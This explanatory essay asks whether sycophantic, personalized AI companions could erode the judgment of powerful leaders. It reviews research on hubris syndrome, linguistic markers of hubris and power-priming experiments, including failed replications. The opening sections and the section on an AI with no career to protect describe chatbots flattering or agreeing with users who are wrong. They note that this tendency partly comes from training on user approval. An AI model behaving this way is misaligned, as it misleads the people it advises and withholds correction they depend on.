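# Personalized AI Companions and the Judgment of Powerful People

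## Why might an agreeable AI be a particular risk for powerful people?

People who run companies, ministries and armies depend on others to catch their mistakes. An aide might question a figure, a lawyer might object to a clause, or a cabinet might ask why a plan has to happen this year. Leaders can lose some of this help as they rise, because the people below them are afraid of losing their jobs. They can now also consult chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer at any hour and on almost any subject. Smith Business Insight's *Do Chatbots Expand or Narrow Leaders’ Perspectives?*, from a Canadian business school, describes executives who use chatbots to supplement the advice of trusted associates, and some who use them to replace it.

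AI companions are known to often agree with users who are wrong, which can harm anyone. Powerful people, meaning those whose decisions bind or affect many others, may be at particular risk because they already hear few objections. An agreeable AI could crowd out the objections that remain and, over the years, worsen their judgment. No study has yet followed powerful people through long use of such a system, so this concern rests on a chain of hypotheses, some better supported than others.

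An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses repeatedly as a confidant or adviser, whether it is marketed as a companion or as a general assistant. Personalization means adapting the AI's replies to one user, through a stored profile, a memory of past conversations or the user's own instructions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the latest version explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Much of this is for convenience, because users don't have to explain their business again every day, but the same memory also contains a lot of information about what they already believe.

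*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users to excess. Endorsing a sound plan is therefore fine, and agreement becomes a fault only when the situation calls for correction or neutrality. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with a user's positions from praise of the user as a person, and notes that both can be subtle, conveyed through tone or what the reply leaves out. It also points out that dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere, self-interested praise of people with power or status. AI researchers mostly dropped the motive and the powerful target from the definition, but the hypothesis about leaders is again about sycophancy toward powerful people.

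An agreeable AI could put self-correction at risk. Self-correction means noticing and revising one's own mistaken beliefs or decisions, either alone or because somebody objects. In Board Agenda (2026), Kevin Morrell, a professor of strategy, uses John Stuart Mill's phrase "collision with error" to describe correction through objections, and is concerned that a chatbot removes this collision.

### Where correction enters a decision

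In an invented case, the chief executive of a company that makes industrial pumps has half decided to buy a fast-growing software firm for $400 million. She met the founder at a conference and liked him. She doesn't know that two customers supply most of the firm's revenue and that one of them is about to leave.

An analyst on her finance team may spot this while building the forecast. Whether she hears of it depends on the analyst, the analyst's manager and the finance chief, any of whom may judge that the boss would rather not know. The lawyers who review the target's contracts will read the clause that lets the customer walk away, and they risk breaching their professional duties if they stay silent. The proposal then goes to the board. *Using AI in the Boardroom* (DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz) counts a board's one-step separation from daily operations among its strengths, because it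 lets directors ask challenging questions about strategy. But directors work largely from papers that the company itself supplies, which according to Fortune (2025) always involves a degree of filtering. If nobody stops the purchase, she will learn about the weakness only when the customer leaves and revenue collapses, at a cost of $400 million.

An AI could replace part of this process. She asks it about the deal, gets a reassuring answer and never rings her finance chief, so nobody asks the analyst. It could also add to the process without removing anything. She consults everyone as before, but brings a polished memo that answers the likely objections in advance, so the directors face a better-defended version of the same mistake. Or it could improve the process. She uploads the accounts and asks what could go wrong. She reads about the two customers in the first paragraph of the reply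 and rings the finance chief with a better question.

The software may be identical in all of these cases. In TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, the industry analyst Kashyap Kompella imagines an acquisition much like this one and blames the request. In his example, an advocate of the deal has chosen the evidence, the chief executive has asked for a justification when she needed an evaluation, and the resulting number makes guesswork look precise.

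### The four claims

The hypothesis runs as follows:

1. Power reduces the correction a person receives and heeds.
2. A personalized AI adds private, constant agreement.
3. That agreement worsens judgment.
4. The harm grows with the user's power.

The full hypothesis requires all four claims to be true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 41 percent. The claims also require quite different kinds of evidence.

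Power may reduce correction in two ways: subordinates may hold back criticism, and leaders may ignore the criticism they hear. Researchers could test the first by comparing what subordinates write in private with what they say in meetings, or by planting the same error in a junior colleague's plan and in the boss's and counting how many people point it out. They could test the second by giving identical advice to people with more and less power and measuring how far each person's judgment moves. Headstrong people may win promotion more often, so researchers would need random assignment, or observations from before and after promotion, to tell whether power causes the trait. A chief executive who ignores advice may also know more than the adviser, so the test needs a question with a known answer. If leaders turned out to hear and use as much criticism as everyone else, agreeable AI would still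 be a problem for them, but one they shared with everyone else.

The claim about private, constant agreement concerns both how the AI behaves and how leaders use it. The AI's behavior is fairly easy to test. Researchers could give a system the flawed acquisition plan, once with no history and once with months of the chief executive's conversations in memory, and compare how often it mentions the two customers in each case. They should also give the plan to competent human advisers, because an AI that misses the flaw half the time is less worrying if the finance chief misses it as often. Researchers already measure agreeableness in current systems, though their tests count different things. Leaders' use is much harder to study because it requires records of how often and how privately they talk to these systems, and whether they ask for criticism. It would count against the claim if leaders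 routinely shared their transcripts with staff or used the AI mainly to attack their own plans.

These two claims are also in tension, because if the chief executive's staff already agree with everything she says, one more agreeing voice should change very little. The hypothesis therefore requires that the AI either displace her remaining dissenters or carry more weight than her staff's agreement does. The second is plausible. She knows that her vice president wants a promotion, so she can discount his enthusiasm. The AI has no promotion to gain, and she may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion even when it is largely a tidier version of her own. Researchers could measure whether leaders do trust an AI's praise more than a subordinate's, and much of the case for the hypothesis depends on the answer.

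*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that an agreeable AI can worsen judgment in several steps. Repeated praise gives users an unrealistic view of themselves, they get used to affirmation and start to disregard contradictory feedback, and with less practice at reflection they lose some of their ability to correct themselves. Each step could fail. For example, people might discount the flattery the way they discount advertising, in which case it wouldn't worsen their judgment. A direct test would randomly assign people to an agreeable or a neutral AI and then score their decisions. Scoring matters because people can become more confident without deciding any worse, particularly if the AI also gave them useful facts. To test for a lasting loss of self-correction, researchers would have to take the AI away after some months and see whether users had become worse at finding their own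 errors.

One reason an agreeable AI may do more harm when its user is powerful is that the user's mistakes affect more people. Dean McKeown, who directs AI programs for executives, told Smith Business Insight that a wrong decision at the top of a large organization might hurt thousands of people. This assumes that nobody catches the error before it takes effect. A board can still vote down a chief executive's plan, but a founder who controls the voting shares has no such check. The risk therefore depends on how much a person can do unchecked, which can't be judged from rank alone.

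Powerful people might also be more susceptible to an agreeable AI, so that the same amount of agreement distorts their judgment more than other people's. This is an empirical claim, and testing it would require people with different levels of power to use the same AI on the same problems. Even if powerful people are no more susceptible than anyone else, their mistakes could still have more serious consequences.

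### Overconfidence, hubris and delusion

"Worse judgment" can mean at least three conditions, which differ in how long they last, how common they are and who is qualified to identify them. Commentary on leaders and chatbots often fails to distinguish between them.

The ordinary risk is overconfidence, which means being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. *The trouble with overconfidence*, a 2008 paper by Don Moore and Paul Healy, distinguishes three forms. Overestimation is thinking you performed better than you did, as when a chief executive believes her last acquisition saved $30 million a year but it saved $10 million. Overplacement is ranking yourself too highly against others, as when she thinks she is the best dealmaker in her industry but is about average. Overprecision is being too certain about what is true. For example, she is almost certain that next year's revenue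 will fall between $95 million and $105 million, when a realistic range would be $50 million to $130 million. All three forms compare a belief with the facts, so a very confident executive who turns out to be right was not overconfident. A person can also be overconfident about one subject, such as software firms, and realistic about another, such as pumps.

The psychiatrist Jean-Paul Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, describes the proposed "hubris syndrome" as a personality change that follows substantial power or overwhelming success. It requires grandiosity, along with recklessness or something close to it. No official classification of disorders includes it. Hubris is a lasting change of conduct, so one bad acquisition wouldn't qualify. A clearer case would be an executive who used to invite argument but, five years into the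 job, cancels the meetings where it happened, dismisses the finance chief for raising concerns about two customers, and tells the board that opposing a deal means opposing the company. If she already behaved this way at 25, power did not cause it, so evidence of hubris must include her conduct before she took office as well as after.

In clinical terms, a delusion is a fixed false belief that a person keeps despite plain evidence against it. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a user who believed he was the "chosen one" and whose chatbot confirmed it. To be delusional, the chief executive in the invented case would have to believe something like that the software firm's founder was sending her messages through its annual report, and that only the AI could decode them. Delusions are harder to identify in powerful people because some beliefs that would sound grandiose or paranoid in anyone else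 are true of them. Thousands of livelihoods do depend on the chief executive, and two of her directors may well be plotting to remove her.

Evidence about one of these conditions is weak evidence about the others. An experiment that makes volunteers overconfident for half an hour doesn't show whether years of the same treatment would change anyone's character. Similarly, the case of a patient who became delusional during heavy chatbot use is weak evidence about a healthy minister who drafts speeches with one. Agreeable AI could make many leaders slightly overconfident, push a few toward hubris and almost never contribute to delusion.

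### The rival hypothesis: an AI with no career to protect

If leaders lose correction as they rise, mainly because people are afraid to speak up, one can argue that AI is a particular benefit to them rather than a risk. An analyst has a mortgage, a finance chief wants to be the next chief executive, and directors want to keep their seats. An AI has no bonus, promotion or office friendships to protect, so the usual reasons for keeping quiet don't apply to it. It can also read every contract in the file, and a chief executive can admit a doubt to it without looking weak in front of colleagues. On this view, leaders hear more of the truth from an AI than from their staff, and those who hear the least now gain the most.

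Some leaders describe using it that way. Smith Business Insight quotes Jeff Maggioncalda, as chief executive of the online education company Coursera, saying in 2023 that he asked ChatGPT where his biases and blind spots might be. In *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), published by New Zealand's Institute of Directors, the technology executive Brandon Hutcheson describes a European family company that gave an AI a place at its board meetings, with no vote and no power to recommend anything. The preparatory work, which Hutcheson says needed only traceable records and no AI, showed that on contested items one director in three had written down doubts without voicing them. The AI then tracked who spoke, how often anyone challenged a proposal and how fast the board agreed, and reported the patterns after each meeting. Hutcheson says the gap between directors' private notes and spoken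 views almost disappeared. His account covers only one company, with no comparison board, and he has a stake in the project. It does illustrate a version of the rival hypothesis that its supporters tend to overlook, in which AI helps mainly by getting people to voice their own objections.

An AI has no career to protect, which removes one motive for flattery, but developers train these systems partly on feedback that rewards answers users like, as TechTarget explains. An adviser also needs some way to press an objection. Engelland (2026), in *AI as executive advisor*, argues that a leader can easily ignore a single AI answer when it is unwelcome and exploit it when it suits. A finance chief can raise the matter again, refuse to sign, or go to the chairman. An AI normally can't, and its makers may not want it to. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads OpenAI's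 guidance as telling the model to warn people about a foolish choice and then let them make it. That is a reasonable way to treat an adult, but it also lets a chief executive end the objection by closing the window.

A fair test would give the same flawed plans to an AI and to a leader's own staff, under the conditions in which each really works, and record who raises the flaw and whether the leader then changes the decision. The AI has to be compared with the advisers that leader actually has. If the pump maker's finance chief would have told its leader about the two customers, an AI that mentions them half the time is a poor substitute. If her staff had stopped telling her about problems years ago, the same AI could be her best adviser.

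## What is hubris syndrome, and does power cause it?

An AI companion can worsen a hubris-like decline in leaders only if leaders undergo such declines. The idea that power causes them comes mainly from David Owen, a doctor who went into politics and was Britain's foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979. In 2009 he and Jonathan Davidson, a psychiatrist at Duke University, published a paper in the medical journal *Brain* on whether hubris syndrome is an acquired personality disorder. The word "acquired" is contentious because psychiatrists expect a personality disorder to appear by early adulthood, whereas Owen and Davidson were describing people who change much later, after they gain power.

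### The 14 features

Owen and Davidson proposed 14 features. Nine also appear among the criteria for narcissistic, antisocial or histrionic personality disorder in DSM-IV, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual at the time. They considered the other five unique to hubris syndrome. Gerald Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, lists all 14, which fall into four rough groups:

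| Group | Shared with a personality disorder | Unique to hubris syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Glory and image | Sees the world as a place for self-glorification; acts mainly to improve personal image; cares too much about presentation | None |
| Mission and identity | Speaks with messianic zeal | Identifies self with the nation or organization; uses the royal "we" |
| Certainty | Has excessive self-confidence; shows contempt for others; feels accountable only to history or God | Is unshakably sure that history or God will vindicate them |
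| Running things | Loses contact with reality; neglects the nuts and bolts of policy | Is restless and impulsive; lets moral rectitude override practicality, cost and outcome |

Seven of the nine shared features come from narcissistic personality disorder. An executive who tells her board that opposing a deal means opposing the company shows one of the unique features, because she no longer separates herself from the organization.

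The label applies only to a person who held substantial power for some time before the features developed and who shows at least three of the 14, including at least one of the five unique to the syndrome. A history of major depressive illness rules out the label, which is meant to keep the syndrome separate from bipolar disorder. In a 2014 interview with The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Owen said the syndrome applies only to people with no mental illness whose personalities had been normal.

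This is a loose rule. Russell objects that none of the features is necessary. Any of 280 different sets of three would satisfy the rule, and two leaders could both qualify without sharing a feature. The rule also makes false positives likely. Suppose a biographer looking through any politician's career had a one-in-ten chance of finding something that resembled each feature, whether or not the politician was hubristic. If those chances were independent, about 13 percent of politicians would qualify. If each chance were one in five, 47 percent would.

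### Who received the label

Owen and Davidson used biographies, historical accounts and what was known about leaders' health to study the US presidents and UK prime ministers of the previous hundred years, about 18 people in each office. They concluded that four prime ministers had developed the syndrome: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. According to The Psychologist, George W. Bush was the only president they considered a definite case. They found only hubristic traits in several other leaders, including Franklin Roosevelt, John F. Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Winston Churchill. Five cases in about 36 leaders is 14 percent, roughly what the one-in-ten error rate would produce by itself, so evidence that the syndrome exists has to come from the case histories, not the number of cases.

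Russell thinks Bush's and Blair's careers are too recent to judge, so he looks at Lloyd George instead. Lloyd George became prime minister in 1916 at the head of a wartime coalition. His power over the War Cabinet came from talent and personality, and he took care to conciliate colleagues. After the victory in 1918, people acclaimed him as the man who won the war. He won another election, extended unemployment insurance and created a Ministry of Health. By 1921 and 1922, he was interfering in other ministers' departments and had become fascinated by the world stage, going to one international conference after another. The newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook later wrote that Lloyd George's virtues had turned to failings and that he had "committed the crime of arrogance".

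Arrogance toward colleagues fits two of the features, excessive self-confidence and contempt for others. The fascination with the world stage arguably fits a third, self-glorification. But the label also requires at least one of the five unique features, and none of these is among them. A rater could count the conferences as restlessness, or the interference in departments as a sign that he identified himself with the nation. Both readings are defensible, but he may also have been an overstretched prime minister trying to hold a failing coalition together. Beaverbrook had worked to bring that coalition down, so he isn't a neutral witness.

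The label also depends on who applies it. Russell's other example is Nixon, in whom he sees strong evidence of the syndrome, especially after the landslide re-election of 1972. Owen and Davidson did not count Nixon as a definite case. Russell also describes Nixon's depression and alcohol misuse, which make it harder to attribute his behavior to power.

### Did power cause the change?

Owen relies partly on the accounts of associates to show that leaders changed after gaining power. *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, an interview with him in The Conversation, cites associates of Thatcher and Blair who thought each had changed after years in office. Associates see a leader up close, often for decades, but those who have lost an argument or a job may remember the early years as better than they were.

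Hindsight is a problem for the whole method. Owen criticizes Bush and Blair for invading Iraq without adequate plans for the aftermath. If the occupation had gone well, biographers might have described the same certainty as resolve. Owen and Davidson knew how every career had ended, and nobody rated the records with names and outcomes removed. Owen had also led a rival party while Thatcher was prime minister, and he met Blair several times between 1998 and 2003. The psychiatrist Simon Wessely, whose commentary Russell discusses, asked whether the insights came from Owen the doctor or Owen the politician.

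Selection could explain much of the pattern. Voters and boards tend to choose confident people, so leaders as a group will look unusually confident even if power doesn't change them. *Power and Autistic Traits*, a 2016 paper, suggests a mixture of selection and change in powerful people who seem somewhat autistic, with power often strengthening tendencies that were already stronger than average.

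Selten, the psychiatrist who wants the syndrome considered for official recognition, replies that most people who develop it probably functioned very well beforehand, because it is hard to win elections or build a brilliant career while displaying exaggerated pride and contempt for others. This is a good argument that hubristic leaders behaved differently before they gained power, but a weaker argument that they felt differently. An ambitious politician can hide his contempt for colleagues while he needs their votes and stop hiding it once he doesn't, so his conduct would change when he took office without any change in his character.

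If years in power change how leaders think, constant agreement from a chatbot could plausibly add to the change. But if power only removes the need to be polite, an agreeable AI may have little effect on character, although it could still make a contemptuous leader more confident in a bad plan.

Leaders' judgment also varies for reasons other than hubris. Russell compares Kennedy's handling of the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961 and the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962. During the invasion, Kennedy was receiving poorly coordinated treatment that included amphetamines and steroids. By the missile crisis, a new specialist had taken over and reduced the harmful combination, and Kennedy was much more effective. He had also set up a committee of advisers, whose advice he followed, and he could learn from the failed invasion. His health, advisers and experience all improved while he held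 the same office, so it's difficult to say which of them helped. It's also difficult to identify the cause when a leader's judgment gets worse. Russell suggests that some hubristic behavior may be an excessive reaction to severe stress, and a war can give a leader both more power and more stress.

Power alone can't cause the syndrome, because about 31 of the 36 leaders held the same offices without receiving the label. Testing whether it contributes would require a comparison group of equally ambitious people who never reached those offices, and the 2009 paper had none.

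Owen and Davidson claimed that the syndrome tends to fade after leaders lose power, and Owen (2010) repeated this in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*. If true, this would be important evidence that power causes the syndrome, since a lifelong trait shouldn't disappear when someone leaves office. Nixon's health was improving within months of his resignation, and he later regained respect as an elder statesman, but resigning had also freed him from the threat of impeachment. Several features of the syndrome are also hard to show out of office, because a former prime minister has no policy details to neglect or ministers to overrule. Selten knows of no systematic study of leaders after they leave power, and says that anecdotal evidence suggests their lack of self-criticism often persists.

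### Is it a valid diagnosis?

Hubris syndrome isn't in DSM-5-TR, the current American manual, or ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification. That doesn't refute it, since official recognition can take years. Russell himself described bulimia nervosa in 1979, and the WHO adopted his description in its classification in 1992.

Selten assesses the syndrome using a method that the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze published in 1970. They asked for five kinds of evidence before accepting a diagnosis: a clear clinical description, laboratory findings, separation from other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of their families.

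The description of symptoms is the strongest part of the hubris syndrome proposal. Selten calls Owen and Davidson's account very good, though he finds that some features combine several symptoms and that 12 of the 14 refer to some form of grandiosity. His own version therefore requires grandiosity for a diagnosis, which answers Russell's objection that the original list made no feature necessary. Unlike Owen, Selten would allow the diagnosis in someone who already had a personality disorder, so they would not always diagnose the same people.

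Selten can offer only studies of leaders' language as laboratory findings. He thinks the most important challenge is distinguishing hubris syndrome from other disorders. In his view, it isn't so hard to tell apart from mania or the effects of cocaine, but it is harder to tell apart from narcissistic personality disorder. Owen said in New York that he and Davidson did not know exactly how the syndrome and narcissistic personality disorder were related, and *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership* (2025) still treats the question as unsettled. The Carlat Report's 2025 podcast for psychiatrists, *Environmentally Induced Narcissism*, warns that hypomania, a milder form of mania, can also mimic the syndrome.

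There is no systematic follow-up, and Selten thinks family studies would be of little use because great power usually comes to only one member of a family. By his account, the syndrome has little support beyond a good description and some suggestive language research. He concludes that it deserves consideration for the diagnostic manuals, but he doesn't claim that it has earned a place in them.

Nobody knows whether experts would agree on who has hubris syndrome, which is a basic obstacle to studying it. Researchers usually test agreement by having several clinicians observe the same interview, but a hubristic president is unlikely to agree to be interviewed. Selten suggests that a group of experts could instead follow heads of government who have been in office for more than eight or ten years.

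Some critics think it is a mistake to call hubris a disease at all. Russell quotes the psychiatrist Seamus MacSuibhne, who argues that leaders growing out of control are a political problem. He may well be right, but the hypothesis about AI requires only that holding power makes people's judgment worse. That would be just as serious if the problem were political rather than medical.

### Can researchers hear hubris in a leader's speech?

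Since powerful people rarely agree to psychological tests, researchers have looked for signs of hubris in what they say in public. In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, including Owen, (2014) compared Thatcher and Blair, who had both received the label, with John Major, who had not. They used the three prime ministers' answers to questions in Parliament, which are less scripted than speeches, and tracked particular words and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the language is.

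Entropy fluctuated in all three prime ministers, but it trended upward in Thatcher and Blair during their supposedly hubristic periods. Blair increasingly used "I", "me" and "sure". Throughout their time in office, Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did at any point in his.

That last result weakens the causal claim, because if Thatcher and Blair already spoke differently from Major at the start, years in power can't have caused the difference. The choice of markers is also rather flexible. The researchers connect hubris with both Blair's growing use of "I" and a preference for "we" over "I", so an increase in either pronoun could support the hypothesis. With only three leaders, any difference might just reflect Major's personality or his weaker position in Parliament.

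The historical part of the study is more relevant to the effects of losing criticism. According to the Maudsley Philosophy Group's summary of *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, Thatcher's hubris first appeared during celebrations of victory in the Falklands War and then subsided, possibly because of her deputy, William Whitelaw. After he resigned, it returned and divided her cabinet. This is consistent with a trusted colleague having restrained her. But by then she had been in office for more than eight years and had won a third election, either of which might explain the change.

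Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, come closer to testing for change because they compared prime ministers with their earlier selves. They analyzed 454 short, mostly spontaneous contributions to parliamentary debates by the four people who led Hungary between 1998 and 2018. The share of Viktor Orbán's first-person pronouns that were plural ("we" rather than "I") rose from 42 percent in his first term to 57 percent in his second, and was 54 percent in his third. For Ferenc Gyurcsány, the other leader with more than one term, it rose from 23 percent in his first term to 54 percent in his second. Hungarian verb endings, which also show whether the subject is "I" or "we", shifted in the same direction.

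A change within the same person can't be due to selection alone, so this is better evidence than a comparison between leaders. But it shows only a change in pronouns. Magyari and colleagues acknowledge that high-status people tend to say "we" more, perhaps because they are thinking about the group. Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats before his second term, so he may simply have been speaking for more people. The Gyurcsány result also rests on very little speech, since his first-term sample contained only 26 of these pronouns, about six of them plural.

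Research on chief executives has similar problems. *Linguistic Markers of CEO Hubris* (Akstinaite, Robinson and Sadler-Smith, 2019) compared interviews with five supposedly hubristic executives (Steve Jobs, Howard Schultz, Elon Musk, Jamie Dimon and Travis Kalanick) and five supposedly non-hubristic ones (Jeff Bezos, Mark Parker, Robert Iger, Mike Bloomberg and John Chambers). The first five had a reputation for hubris in both academic articles and the media. The other five had appeared in at least two rankings of admired or successful leaders. So the study compared people known for arrogance with people known for success, although someone could easily be known for both.

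The researchers scored the interviews on 73 categories of language. They counted a category as a marker of hubris if the hubristic group's average was higher than both the other executives' and the general population's, or lower than both. If the three averages fell in random order, the hubristic group would rank highest in about 24 categories and lowest in about 24. In the first pass, it ranked highest in 23 and lowest in 23. The researchers then checked the results by replacing each hubristic executive in turn with Donald Trump, but four of the five people stayed the same each time, so similar results were expected. The final list of strong markers includes both a tone of certainty and a tentative tone.

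Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022), in *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, tried machine learning on the same ten executives. Using 17 of the earlier markers, their programs sorted the executives correctly between 10 and 50 percent of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Accuracy rose to between 63 and 85 percent when they instead used individual words and selected the most predictive ones. They had too little data to test the programs on other executives, which they acknowledge is the gold standard. With only ten people in the sample, a program might learn to recognize how Starbucks executives talk rather than hubris.

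Craig and Amernic (2018), in *Are There Language Markers of Hubris in CEO Letters to Shareholders?*, show why a comparison group matters. They first analyzed 23 letters by John Browne of BP, Fred Goodwin of the Royal Bank of Scotland and Rupert Murdoch of News Corporation, who all had a reputation for hubris. The letters scored unusually high on "realism", their software's measure of concrete, everyday language. They then found the same thing in a much larger set of letters from other companies, and concluded that this language was probably typical of chief executives' letters to shareholders rather than a marker of hubris.

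None of these studies checked whether leaders' decisions got worse as their language changed. Selten's other proposal, to follow successful young politicians and business people over time, would at least record what they were like before they became powerful. Researchers could also compare candidates who barely won an election with candidates who barely lost, since luck accounts for much of the difference between them. Raters who didn't know who had won could score interviews from before the vote and from several years later. If the winners became more contemptuous of advice and the losers didn't, it would be hard to attribute the change to the kind of person who runs for office.

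## Do experiments show that power makes people listen less?

Psychologists can't randomly assign people to high office, but they can randomly choose which participants in an experiment are made to feel powerful. Any difference that then appears between the groups probably comes from that feeling rather than from the kind of person who seeks power.

Most of these experiments use power priming, which briefly makes participants feel powerful. In the most popular version, which the psychologist Adam Galinsky and two colleagues introduced in 2003, some participants write a few sentences about a time they had power over someone else, such as when coaching a team. Others write about a time someone had power over them, such as when waiting for a teacher's grade. Both groups then do a task that seems unrelated to the writing.

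### The letter E and the sarcastic email

The best-known results concern perspective-taking, or working out what another person sees, knows or feels. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues asked participants to draw a capital E on their own foreheads after the writing task. An E that reads correctly from the drawer's own point of view looks backward to anyone facing them. Participants who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it that way than those who had recalled being in someone else's power. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less inclined to adopt another person's viewpoint unprompted.

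They also tested whether people take into account that others may not know what they themselves know. In one experiment, 42 students read a story in which they and a colleague eat at a fancy restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend. The meal is poor, and the colleague emails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students know this is sarcasm, but the friend has no way to tell. The students then rated how sincere the friend would find the email. The average rating was 3.74 among those who had recalled having power and 4.84 among those who had recalled lacking it, so the first group was more inclined to assume that the friend would notice the sarcasm. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the first group would give a lower rating than a random person from the second about 71 percent of the time.

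In a third test, participants who had recalled power were less accurate than a neutral comparison group at identifying other people's emotional expressions.

If leaders make the same mistakes, they may misjudge why their staff are quiet. The pump maker's chief executive knows she would never punish her finance chief for speaking up, so she might assume he would tell her if the software deal worried him. But he may stay quiet because he doesn't know he wouldn't be punished.

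The email result has not held up. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the experiment with students at 20 North American universities and an online sample, after asking the original researchers for advice on the design. Among 2,969 participants, the average ratings were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The person who had recalled power would now give the lower rating about 51 percent of the time. The replication's 95 percent confidence interval (-0.04 to 0.10) does not overlap with the original's (0.12 to 1.41).

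One possible explanation from defenders of the method is that the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue this in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, which Galinsky co-wrote. A student who struggles to think of an occasion might end up feeling less powerful than before. Ebersole and colleagues found that participants who wrote longer essays didn't show a larger effect, but length is only a rough guide to how easily people remembered something, so this doesn't rule the explanation out. Still, if the method works only on people who have a suitable memory ready, it is less dependable than its popularity suggests.

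Many Labs 3 repeated only the email experiment. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, a conference poster by Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), repeated the forehead experiment in person and adapted it for online participants in the US and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.33. That interval is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction, so the forehead result has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

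### Do people with power misread emotions?

Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2013), in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy*, list 16 earlier results on power and the understanding of other people. Power was linked to worse understanding in six and better understanding in five, and the other five showed no significant difference. The 11 significant results include three from Galinsky's team, all linking power to worse understanding, and three from Schmid Mast's team, all linking it to better understanding. The two teams got opposite results even when they used the same test of emotion recognition after the same kind of writing task.

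Bombari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, which statistically combines earlier studies, that found that people with more power were slightly more accurate at reading others. The correlation was 0.07, so power accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in accuracy. The result did not differ significantly whether "power" meant a dominant personality, a real position or a feeling that researchers had induced in a laboratory. This is fairly good evidence against the general claim that power makes people bad at reading others.

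In one of the 16 results, people with power in a role-play were worse at reading their partners' signals, but Bombari and colleagues attribute this to the subordinates, whose signals were more ambiguous. If this also happens in offices, a chief executive with excellent social skills could still misread her staff because their signals would be harder to interpret.

### What recalling power leaves out

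A student who remembers coaching a team has no power over anyone in the laboratory, and if anything the experimenter has power over the student. Schaerer, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior*, report that 54 percent of the methods researchers use to vary power rely on experiences like this, especially recalling an episode. Only 31 percent give participants something closer to real power, such as a manager's role or control over resources. Galinsky co-wrote the paper, so he is partly describing the limits of a method he helped invent.

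Laboratory tasks barely hold participants accountable, whereas organizations try to hold managers accountable. Laboratory participants also usually meet only once, while a manager may deal with the same people for years. Because of these differences, experiments could overstate or understate how much power reduces listening. An executive whose board reviews her decisions may listen more carefully than a student with nothing at stake, but ten years of deferential staff could make her listen less than any student would after a five-minute essay.

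The duties of a powerful position may also matter. The same review describes experiments in which people with power who focused on how it felt processed information less carefully than people without power. Those who focused on what others expect of the powerful processed it more thoroughly than people without power. A new minister who takes the job seriously might therefore become more careful.

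Many of the experiments also lack a neutral control group. If researchers compare only people who recalled having power with people who recalled lacking it, either memory could have caused the difference. Someone who has just written about a bullying boss might be unusually anxious about what other people think, and so might draw the E so that others can read it. The forehead and email experiments both have this problem. To learn about leaders, researchers need to compare powerful people with ordinary people, most of whom haven't just been recalling a time when they lacked power.

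*Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies. Of these, 64 percent compared high power only with low power, and 17 percent included high-power, low-power and neutral groups. In more than half of the studies without a neutral group, the researchers still credited the result to high power, while in only 6 percent they credited it to low power.

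Researchers still use this design. In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) had 146 students write about having or lacking power, with no neutral group, and then rate how sensitive they felt to other people's emotions. Those who wrote about having power averaged 4.14 out of 7, and the others averaged 5.33, a very large difference of 1.45 standard deviations. But the task changed how powerful the students felt by only 0.55 standard deviations. Oddly, it affected their self-rated sensitivity more than twice as strongly as the feeling it was designed to produce. The students may have matched their answers to the stories they had just written, and their ratings don't show whether they would have misread anybody.

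### How far do people with power move toward advice?

Advice-taking is more relevant to the hypothesis about AI than perspective-taking is. The pump maker's chief executive could understand her finance chief's worries perfectly and still ignore them, and she corrects her mistake only if she changes her mind. Advice-taking means how far a person moves an initial judgment toward someone else's advice. Researchers usually measure it with a fraction:

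weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − initial estimate)

Suppose the chief executive expects the software firm to earn $60 million in revenue next year. Her finance chief estimates $40 million, and she lowers her forecast to $56 million. She has moved $4 million of the $20 million between their estimates, so her weight on his advice is 0.2. The weight would be 0 if she ignored him and 1 if she adopted his number. When two people are equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 is usually a good choice, because averaging lets some of their errors cancel out. If she really knows more than he does, she should move less than halfway.

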